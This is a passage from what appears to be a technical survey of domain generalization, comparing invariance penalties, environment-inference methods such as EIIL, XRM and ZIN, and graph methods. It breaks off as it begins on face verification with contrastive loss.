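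PACS is almost too easy to be a useful test of large pretrained models. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with ERM on the features of a large CLIP model reached 98.6% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for ERM in DomainBed. Adding information about the environment raised accuracy by 1.4 points with a small DINOv2 model, another pretrained image network, but by only 0.2 points with a large one and not at all with the large CLIP model. CLIP learned from pictures on the web, which probably included many sketches and cartoons, so the "unseen" styles may not have been new to it.

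Results also depend on how much of the network the developer retrains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method that improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed collections when the pretrained network stayed fixed. When the whole network was retrained on PACS, with photographs as the test environment, the method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest case because the network was pretrained on ImageNet, so the three methods may not score so similarly on sketches.

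A broader comparison also favoured simple methods. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods, including IRM and group DRO, on 168 pairs of training and test data. Standard *data augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images, did best overall. General vision-language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did well on simple datasets but much worse on complex real ones. However, the study was an unfavourable test for IRM because, in its example of a spurious correlation, every square in the training data is red, which leaves a penalty no variation to act on.

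Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) had better results outside image classification. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, they predicted damaging drill-bit vibrations from one-minute surface recordings, treating each well as an environment. On wells outside the training data, IRM improved performance by 8% over their baseline model. A rival method, which trains the features so that a second network cannot predict which well they came from, improved it by 10%. The share of severe vibrations detected rose from 20% to 60%.

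*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) cites evidence that rankings like these depend on the network, the evaluation rules and the rest of the training procedure, as well as the penalty.

### EmBER: a balancing term derived from a model

The penalties so far begin with a choice of what should be equal across environments. Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, began instead with a model of how environments differ, and derived the balancing term from it. Their method is called EmBER. It assumes that each example has a hidden state $z$, such as a patient's underlying condition. The environment $e$ changes how common each state is, but not how a state produces the measurements $x$ or the label $y$:

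$$p(x, y, z \mid e) = p(z \mid e)\, p(x \mid z)\, p(y \mid z)$$

The relation between measurements and labels can change across environments. Suppose a test result is four times as likely in patients with a hidden condition as in others, and that 10% of patients have the condition in one hospital and 50% in another. A patient with this result has a 31% chance of having the condition in the first hospital and an 80% chance in the second. No single prediction from this result is right in both hospitals, so a penalty that enforces invariance would push the model to ignore useful information.

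Suppose that a patient with this result comes from an unknown hospital, and that both hospitals are the same size. Averaging the two chances gives 55%, which is too low. The result is more common in the second hospital, so the patient is more likely to resemble its patients. The correct weights are 34% and 66%, which give a 63% chance. In a similar example, Slavutsky and colleagues proved that with correct weights the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the number of training environments $m$ grows. With equal weights, the prediction approaches a wrong value as $m$ grows.

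EmBER learns these weights along with everything else, using four neural networks:

1. One estimates the distribution of the hidden state from the measurements, the label and the environment.
2. One predicts the label from the hidden state, in the same way for every environment.
3. One predicts the label from the measurements and the environment. EmBER uses it to average over possible labels, because a new example has none.
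4. One estimates how likely each training environment is, given the measurements.

For a new example, EmBER makes a prediction as if the example came from each training environment in turn, then averages these predictions using the weights from the fourth network.

Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct labels. Slavutsky and colleagues proved that this objective equals an average of separate terms for the environments plus a balancing term:

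$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z; x, y, e)\,\|\,q(z; x, y)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z; x, e)\,\|\,q(z; x)\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the estimated distribution of the hidden state, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first part measures how much the estimates differ between environments when the label is known, and the second measures how much they differ when it is unknown. Because training maximises the objective, the penalty is $-R$, the difference that knowing the label would remove. It has no separate weight $\lambda$, so the developer doesn't have to set one, which is a major source of trouble with the other penalties.

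Slavutsky and colleagues compared EmBER with four other methods in environments held out from training. The figures are accuracies, except for sepsis, where they are AUROC (the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not).

| Task | Environments | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Fishr | EmBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling quasars from stars | Regions of the sky | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.921 |
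| Detecting colorectal cancer from gut bacteria | Study cohorts | 0.587 | 0.588 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.591 |
| Predicting sepsis in intensive care | Hospital units | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.740 |
| A new version of Coloured MNIST | Mixtures of four hidden types | 0.650 | 0.747 | 0.684 | 0.639 | 0.787 |
| Simulated data | Hidden positions | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.928 |

EmBER scored highest in every row, but some differences were not statistically significant. For sepsis, it did significantly better than three of the four other methods, but not IRM ($p = 0.112$). The remaining significance tests compared *negative log-likelihood*, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, rather than accuracy. On this measure, EmBER did significantly better than every other method on quasars and the simulated data. It did not differ significantly from V-REx on colorectal cancer ($p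 = 0.543$), or from IRM ($p = 0.203$) and V-REx ($p = 0.140$) on the coloured digits.

The quasar result is the most convincing. EmBER gave the most weight to the same training region for every test object, and that region's brightness distribution most closely matched the test data. The cancer result is weak. EmBER's loss there was 0.850, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting a 50% chance, so none of the methods produced useful probabilities in the new cohort.

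The simulated data matches EmBER's assumptions by design. Two measurements show the hidden variable's position on a circle but not how many turns it has made, and each extra turn reverses the label's relation to the position. A third measurement weakly indicates the number of turns. With six training environments, EmBER almost matched the best possible accuracy of 0.934. When Slavutsky and colleagues replaced its learned weights with equal ones, accuracy fell to about the level of the other methods.

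With 36 training environments of the same size, ERM reached an accuracy of 0.931 and EmBER 0.932, but EmBER took 16 times as long to train. Adding environments removed almost all of EmBER's advantage in accuracy. With 1,000 measurements per example, most of them pure noise, all five methods performed close to chance.

### LADDER: choosing among environment-specific classifiers

LADDER also drops the requirement of a single rule for all environments. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to extract features for predicting the label and another to extract "style", such as lighting or habitat. They then froze both networks and fitted a separate classifier for each training environment.

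When a new environment appears, LADDER takes a set of its unlabelled examples and measures the distance $d_e$ between their styles and those of each training environment $e$. It keeps the $K$ nearest environments and gives their classifiers the weights

$$w_e = \frac{e^{-d_e/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over those $K$ environments and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. If $\tau = 1$ and the two nearest environments are at distances 1 and 2, their classifiers get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. This works only if environments that look alike also have similar rules for predicting the label. Unlike the penalties, it also requires unlabelled data from the new environment.

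On satellite images of land use, LADDER reached 50.2% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for both ERM and IRM. Weighting all the classifiers equally gave 49.7%, so most of the gain did not come from measuring style. In the worst region, LADDER beat ERM by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs.

The weights mattered far more on camera-trap pictures, where LADDER measured style separately for each camera. It reached 61.7%, compared with 44.4% for equal weights, 42.3% for ERM and 34.6% for IRM. But on macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally, LADDER scored 11.6 and ERM 11.2, so LADDER's improvement was probably mostly on common species.

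### Weak penalties or unsuitable benchmarks?

The gains over ERM may be small because the penalties do not work, or because the benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that the penalties address.

The benchmarks are part of the problem. In the first version of their paper, in 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every DomainBed collection except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labelled as a dog. This is close to covariate shift, where IRM has no theoretical advantage over ERM. They also questioned how realistic the tasks are, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) similarly contrasts the realistic collections with toy problems such as coloured digits, where most methods do beat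 ERM.

Ties on PACS or VLCS are therefore weak evidence against the penalties. Coloured MNIST is stronger evidence because it contains the kind of shift the penalties are meant to handle. IRM and V-REx lost nearly all of their advantage on it when their settings had to be chosen using the training environments, a problem that a more suitable benchmark would not fix.

IRM can imitate ERM by using a tiny penalty weight, yet it scored seven points lower than ERM on DomainNet and almost eight points lower on the camera-trap pictures in the LADDER study. Searching for a good penalty can do harm even when the shift is absent.

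Kostin and colleagues give two further reasons why invariance methods often perform worse than ERM on realistic data. The available environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict poorly in the environment the developer cares about. The hospital example shows the second problem, since the test result is informative in both hospitals even though its meaning differs between them.

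For a developer with recorded environments, ERM with a strong pretrained network is the sensible starting point. A penalty is worth trying if the developer has good reason to think that a misleading cue varies between the training environments, and has some labelled data from a new environment to set the penalty's weight.

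## Inferring environments when none are recorded

Many datasets contain inputs and labels but no record of where each example came from. Someone may have merged photographs from several countries without noting the country, or privacy rules may stop a hospital from storing the department. IRM, V-REx and group DRO then have no environments to compare. Several methods therefore infer environments from the training data and apply one of these objectives to them. On standard benchmarks, the inferred environments often work about as well as recorded ones. However, *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify which features are invariant, so any method that succeeds must rely on some further assumption.

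### EIIL: dividing the data to expose a biased model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed EIIL, which starts from the mistakes of an ordinary model. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model violates the invariance condition as much as possible.
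3. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, using a method such as IRM or group DRO.

The second step reverses IRM. Where IRM keeps the environments fixed and changes the model to lower the penalty, EIIL keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to raise it. Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, so the loss of the reference model $\tilde\Phi$ in that environment becomes

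$$\tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

EIIL then adjusts the probabilities to maximise the gradients that IRMv1 tries to minimise:

$$\max_q \sum_e \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi, q) \right\|$$

For example, in the pooled training data of Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label in 85% of pictures. Suppose the reference model uses only colour and gives the matching class a probability of 85%. For a picture whose colour matches its label, the gradient is −0.26, because a more confident prediction would lower the loss. For every other picture it is +1.47. These gradients average to zero over the pooled data. In the two original environments, where colour matches 80% and 90% of the time, the gradients of $\tilde R^e$ are only +0.04 and −0.04. The search finds the split that puts all the matching pictures in one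 environment and all the others in the second, which gives −0.22 and +0.22, the largest contrast possible.

Colour now always predicts the correct label in one environment and the wrong label in the other, while shape still predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both. Creager and colleagues proved that when the reference model uses only the spurious feature, this split violates the invariance condition as much as possible.

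The third step used IRM for Coloured MNIST and group DRO for the other two tasks in the table. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, some of them toxic, and its groups are comments that mention particular identities. The last column gives the same method's results with recorded environments or groups.

| Task | ERM | EIIL | Recorded environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
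| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

Creager and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic because many of the settings came from earlier work that had tuned them on validation data. For CivilComments, they tuned every method on worst-group accuracy, which requires recorded groups.

EIIL also depends heavily on the reference model. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST. With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, it failed while ERM did well. With so little noise, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model learns shape, and EIIL builds environments in which shape looks unstable. EIIL did well at every noise level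 when a hand-written rule that used only colour replaced the reference model, but writing such a rule requires already knowing the spurious feature.

### XRM: twin networks and flipped labels

A fully trained network is a poor reference model because it has memorised most of the exceptions to its shortcut. Stopping training early leaves more mistakes from which to infer environments, but a developer needs recorded groups to know when to stop. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) compares published results with and without such groups for tuning. Without them, EIIL's worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA.

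Their own method, *cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), needs no recorded groups at any stage. It works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each, so that every example is unfamiliar to one of the twins.
2. During training, check each example against the prediction of the twin that does not train on it. If the prediction differs from the label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that rises with the twin's confidence.
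3. After training, go back to the original labels. Put an example in one environment if either twin misclassifies it, and in the other environment if both classify it correctly.

If $p$ is the probability that the twin gives to its predicted class and $n$ is the number of classes, the probability of replacing the label is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With two classes this equals $2p - 1$. A prediction made with 95% confidence replaces the label 90% of the time, and one made with 60% confidence does so 20% of the time. An untrained network has a confidence of about 50%, so its random mistakes change almost no labels.

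When a picture shows a waterbird on land, the twin that has not trained on it confidently predicts "landbird" because of the background, so the label probably changes to "landbird". The other twin then trains on the relabeled picture, which fits the rule "land means landbird", and relies on backgrounds even more. Its predictions for the first twin's examples shift in the same direction, and the process repeats. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. They estimate that without it, each twin would classify about half of the rare combinations correctly, which would spread those examples over both environments and make the environments less distinct.

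XRM chooses the settings for the twins that leave the most labels changed at the end of training, since each changed label marks a confident mistake on an example the twin did not train on. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels closely tracked the final model's worst-group accuracy. The twins can also sort the validation data into groups, because neither trained on it, and the developer can then tune the final model using its performance on the worst inferred group.

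Pezeshki and colleagues applied group DRO with one group for each combination of label and inferred environment. The table gives worst-group accuracy, always measured on the recorded groups. The first column shows group DRO with each class as a group instead. MetaShift and ImagenetBG are also photo datasets.

| Dataset | Classes as groups | Recorded groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
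| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImagenetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

XRM's eight-point lead over recorded groups comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, XRM averages 79.5% and recorded groups average 80.1%. On Coloured MNIST, Group DRO gains little from the recorded environments because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. XRM separates the pictures where colour matches the label from those where it does not, so a model that relies on colour has a very high loss in one of the groups.

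The inferred groups were less reliable with other training methods. One alternative to group DRO discards examples until all groups are the same size. With XRM's groups instead of recorded ones, this method reached 44.6% rather than 71.1% on CivilComments, and 77.7% rather than 87.1% on Waterbirds.

XRM also did fairly well on five DomainBed collections, where Pezeshki and colleagues used the environments it inferred with the CORAL penalty. On four of them, average accuracy was within 1.2 points of CORAL with recorded environments. On the fifth, DomainNet, it was 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for ERM and 42.0% for CORAL with recorded environments.

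### One dataset with two possible histories

EIIL and XRM both treat the feature that a network learns most readily as the spurious one. Lin and colleagues showed that nothing in the data can confirm this, using a small example with a label and two binary features, which correspond to the shape and colour of a digit. The data come from two environments of equal size, with no record of which environment each data point came from.

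In one possible history, shape is the invariant feature. It determines the label with 75% reliability in both environments, and colour then copies the label with 80% reliability in one environment and 90% in the other. In another possible history, colour is the invariant feature. It determines the label with 85% reliability in both environments, and shape copies the label with 80% reliability in one and 70% in the other. After pooling, the two histories give exactly the same data:

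| Features that match the label | If shape is invariant | If colour is invariant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

If the environments are recorded, the histories are easy to tell apart, because only the invariant feature matches the label equally often in both environments. If they aren't recorded, even unlimited data would not distinguish the histories. This problem is general. Lin and colleagues proved that whenever invariant and spurious features produce a joint distribution of inputs and labels, some other process with different invariant features produces the same distribution.

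They then tested several methods on both histories. Coloured MNIST already follows the history in which shape is invariant. For the other, they built a version of the dataset in which colour is invariant and shape is spurious. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Uses recorded environments | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
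|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL does slightly better than IRM when shape is invariant but much worse when colour is. ERM does well when colour is invariant but poorly when shape is. Only IRM, which is given the recorded environments, does well in both cases.

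No amount of tuning could have made EIIL perform well on both tests. Suppose a predictor gives the label that shape and colour both indicate when they agree, and follows shape in a fraction $q$ of the cases where they disagree. Its accuracy is then $0.10 + 0.65q$ if shape is invariant and $0.85 - 0.75q$ if colour is. EIIL's 67.2% corresponds to $q = 0.88$, which implies 19% on the other test, close to the measured 17.8%. ERM's 14.5% corresponds to $q = 0.07$, which implies 80%. Since the pooled data are the same under both histories, a method must use the same $q$ for both, and the best accuracy it can guarantee is about 45%.

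### What an auxiliary variable must provide

To break the tie, Lin and colleagues used an *auxiliary variable* $Z$, extra information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Developers often have this information without knowing how to divide the data by it. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that gives each example a weight in each of $K$ environments. As Wang and colleagues describe it, ZIN treats the training environments as mixtures of a few basic ones.

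ZIN learns the division and the model together:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the average loss on all the data, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the loss weighted towards environment $k$. All environments share the classifier $\omega$, and $\omega_k$ is the best classifier for environment $k$ alone. The term in brackets is how much environment $k$'s loss would fall if it had its own classifier. It is zero in every environment if the features have a stable relation to the label. ZIN searches for the division of the data into environments that makes the total reduction as large as possible, then for features that keep the reduction small under that division.

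This works only if $Z$ meets two conditions. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known, and $X_v$ for the invariant features. The first condition is that no division based on $Z$ makes the invariant features look unstable:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

The second is that for each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some division based on $Z$ exposes it as unstable:

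$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

The digit example meets both conditions if $Z$ records the original environment. In the history where shape is invariant, the uncertainty after seeing the shape is 0.811 bits with or without $Z$. After seeing the colour, it is 0.610 bits without $Z$ and 0.595 with it. This gap of 0.015 bits is small but enough to identify colour as spurious.

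Lin and colleagues proved that these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the invariant features, given flexible enough classifiers, a suitable penalty weight and some technical assumptions. They also proved that both conditions are necessary, since ZIN discards an invariant feature if the first fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The proofs cover selecting features and linear combinations of them, but not neural networks in general.

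A division computed from the inputs and labels breaks the first condition. The simplest case puts all examples with label 0 in one environment and all those with label 1 in the other. The environment then determines the label, so the remaining uncertainty is zero whatever the features are. In the digit example, the gap becomes 0.811 bits for shape and 0.610 bits for colour, so the penalty would be larger for shape, the invariant feature, than for colour, the spurious one.

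EIIL gives every example its own free weight, so it can divide the examples in any way. When the reference model uses only colour, the search separates examples by whether colour matches the label, which leaves shape stable. This protection for shape depends on the reference model and disappears when that model has learned something else.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, tried to satisfy ZIN's conditions without an auxiliary variable. Their network has one output head per environment, and each example goes to the environment whose head predicts its label best. One term in the training loss makes the heads differ, another prevents the environments from simply following the labels, and a third keeps the invariant model's risk similar across environments. They report that the method depends less on its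 starting model than EIIL does. But it still uses only inputs and labels, so it cannot succeed on both histories of the digit example either.

A suitable auxiliary variable is either unrelated to the label or related to it only through the invariant features, so it cannot be a direct cause or effect of the label. The time and place of a photograph often qualify, but checking this requires some idea of what the invariant features are.

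Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on CelebA. The task was to predict whether a person is smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. ZIN did not receive the gender annotations, but it could use up to seven others: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby. The table gives the lowest accuracy over the test environments.

| Method | Extra information | Worst test accuracy |
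|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.6% |
| EIIL | None | 50.5% |
| ZIN | One annotation | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four annotations | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven annotations | 67.3% |
| IRM | Environments based on gender | 75.0% |

Using one annotation did not improve on ERM, while using seven closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and IRM. This agrees with the second condition, since more annotations give more ways to expose a spurious feature. The first condition probably does not hold exactly, because smiling raises the cheeks and may affect whether an annotator ticks "high cheekbones".

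In a test on satellite data, ZIN's accuracy depended on the choice of auxiliary variable. The models were trained to classify land cover outside Africa and tested in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with location as the auxiliary variable but 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% without any auxiliary variable and ERM 58.3%, so a good guess about the spurious feature can improve accuracy more than a badly chosen auxiliary variable.

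ZIN came closest to its theoretical ideal in simulations where the spurious relation changed halfway through a period and the time of each example was available. In one setting, its worst test accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

### Why XRM can succeed despite the theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues accept that the theorem applies to XRM. They tested XRM on four versions of Coloured MNIST, which form two pairs with identical pooled training data. The table gives test accuracy after training with group DRO on the environments XRM inferred.

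| Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | Invariant feature | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| 75% | 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| 85% | 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| 85% | 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM does better than ERM when shape is the invariant feature and worse when colour is, regardless of which feature better predicts the training labels. Networks learn colour faster than shape, so XRM in effect assumes that the feature learned first is spurious. By contrast, EIIL failed in tests by Creager and colleagues when shape was the better predictor.

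According to the formulas above, a predictor that scores 71% in the first row of the table should score only about 15% in the second, but XRM scored 57%. The two runs must have produced different predictors from equivalent data, perhaps because their training settings differed. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although its direction is clear.

David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM and XRM papers, later restated the idea behind XRM in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). He argues that a network trained to zero error quickly learns a simple pattern that covers most of the examples, and memorises the exceptions. If so, the unseen examples it gets wrong are the exceptions, and XRM groups them into one environment.

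Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how well such mistakes identify the exceptions. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and suppose that the model's prediction follows the spurious feature except for a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples. The share of true exceptions among the model's mistakes is then

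$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For Waterbirds, $\rho$ is 0.95. If $\epsilon = 0.02$, exceptions make up 72% of the mistakes, although they are only 5% of the data. If $\epsilon$ rises to 0.2, their share falls to 17%, and most of the mistakes are ordinary examples. A reference model therefore has to follow the shortcut very closely, and XRM flips labels to make it do so.

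How well a classifier's mistakes identify hidden groups depends on the dataset. Garg and colleagues built a classifier that repeatedly sends its misclassified training examples to a separate "hard" branch. The hard branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water in Waterbirds and 73% of the blond men in CelebA, but only 47% of the corresponding minority in a dataset of skin lesions.

XRM's good results on Waterbirds and CelebA are consistent with the theorem, because the designers of these datasets chose shortcuts that networks learn easily. On a new dataset, XRM is a good choice if the easily learned feature is the misleading one, and ERM is better if that feature is the stable one. The developer has to decide which case applies, and looking at the inferred environments can help. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it separated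 planes against blue skies from other planes, and deer on green landscapes from other deer. A person can use knowledge from outside the dataset to recognise that these backgrounds are unreliable cues.

### The same ambiguity in graphs

Molecules are often represented as graphs, with atoms as points and bonds as links between them. A small part of the molecule, called the invariant part, may cause a property such as binding to a protein, while the rest is only correlated with it. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) asked whether graph methods can find the invariant part without recorded environments.

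In one example, each graph has an invariant piece and a spurious piece. The invariant piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, each piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time. Swapping their roles would leave the pooled data unchanged, so any algorithm that correctly identifies the invariant piece in one case will get it wrong in the other.

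Creating artificial environments does not solve the problem. Some methods split each graph into an estimated invariant piece and an estimated spurious piece, then recombine pieces from different graphs and keep the label that came with the estimated invariant piece. If the estimate swaps the two, the true invariant piece is recombined at random and disagrees with the label half of the time, which makes the spurious piece look even more reliable by comparison.

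Chen and colleagues proposed two assumptions to make the problem solvable. *Variation sufficiency* requires the relation between each spurious piece and the label to change between at least two training environments. *Variation consistency* requires the same piece, either the invariant or the spurious one, to be more informative about the label in every environment. The second assumption excludes their own example, in which the spurious piece is more reliable than the invariant one in one environment and less reliable in the other.

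Variation consistency does not resolve the example from *ZIN*, although they write that it does. In that example, colour matches the label more often than shape does in every environment of both histories. Both histories therefore satisfy both assumptions but still produce the same pooled data.

Their method, GALA, avoids the ambiguity by making a further assumption. It trains an assistant model with ERM and separates the graphs this model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. GALA then looks for the piece that graphs of the same class share across the two sets. The proof that this piece is the invariant one assumes that, within a class, the spurious pieces in the two sets have nothing in common. As with XRM, the model's mistakes have to reveal the spurious feature.

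When this holds, the gains can be large. In simulated graphs where the invariant piece had a strength of 0.7 and the spurious piece 0.9, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. Two graph methods that infer environment labels, MoleOOD and GIL, also did worse than ERM, at 34.8% and 40.1%. On eight more realistic datasets, GALA averaged 73.6 and ERM 65.8. Most of that lead came from a graph version of Coloured MNIST; without it, the averages were 74.3 and 72.1.

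Later work on graphs differs on whether to infer environments. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) learns its features without class labels and, when no environments are available, obtains them by clustering the graphs. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that such clusters may not match the real environments and searches for the invariant part without them. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) also avoids explicit environments because they are hard to model for graphs.

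Clustering can do harm even when it ignores the labels. Suppose an algorithm divided the pooled Coloured MNIST data by colour, the most visible difference between the pictures. Among digits from 5 to 9, the label would be 1 for 94% of the red pictures but 35% of the green ones. The relation between shape and label would then seem to change from one cluster to the other, although it was the same in both original environments.

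### Other sources of information

Data transformations can also supply environments. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, start with a family of transformations, such as rotating a picture by various angles. Each transformation turns the training data into a different environment. Their method learns a distribution $\Pi_\phi$ over the transformations together with the model:

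$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\left[R^{e(\gamma)}(\theta)\right] + \eta\, P(\theta;\Pi_\phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\|\,\Pi_0)$$

Here $\gamma$ identifies one transformation and $e(\gamma)$ is the environment it creates. $P$ is a balancing penalty such as that of IRM or V-REx, and the last term keeps the distribution $\Pi_\phi$ close to an initial choice $\Pi_0$. For losses between 0 and 1, Matymov and colleagues showed that the average risk rises by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(G\|\Pi_\phi)/2}$ when the transformations follow a different distribution $G$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore adds at most 0.1 to the average risk.

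The bound covers only the transformations in the family. Randomising the backgrounds in Waterbirds would teach a model to ignore them, but a developer would include that transformation only after suspecting that backgrounds are misleading. The choice of transformations thus replaces XRM's assumption about easy features. Its advantage is that a developer can state it openly and discuss it with someone who knows the subject.

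Even recorded environments have to differ in the right ways, as *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) confirms. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with $\gamma$, which is larger when the averages of the spurious features vary more between environments. In one of their models, the number of examples required is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

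Zhou and colleagues also constructed cases in which an exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data, but would take impractically long. Any fast algorithm that succeeded on the same data would also solve another problem that they assume to be hard. If that assumption holds, a penalty can fail in these worst cases even with good environments and enough data.

Knowing that a hidden attribute such as hair colour belongs to a whole class helps to infer environments under class-level shift, because the attribute's frequency then varies between small random samples of classes.

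## Why verification fails when new classes come from a different population

Small samples of classes are useful only if the network's task still makes sense for classes outside its training data. In face recognition, that task is verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

### Comparing people the network has never seen

Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, describe how a modern system verifies a person's identity. When a person enrols, a neural network turns their photograph into a list of numbers, which the system stores. At the door, the network turns a new photograph into a second list. The system then scores how similar the two lists are and accepts the person if the score passes a threshold.

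The network does not need to have been trained on images of the person it verifies. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that face recognition algorithms have no built-in notion of any individual and usually process people who were not in their training data. In *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun designed their training method for such cases, where there are very many classes, each class has few examples, and the classes are not known in advance.

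The list of numbers is the *representation* $g(z)$ of a photograph $z$. Training should place photographs of one person close together and photographs of different people far apart. A common way to do this is the *contrastive loss*, for which Slavutsky and Benjamini cite Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. For a pair of photographs at distance $d$, it is

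$$\ell = y\,d^2 + (1-y)\max(0,\ m-d)^2$$

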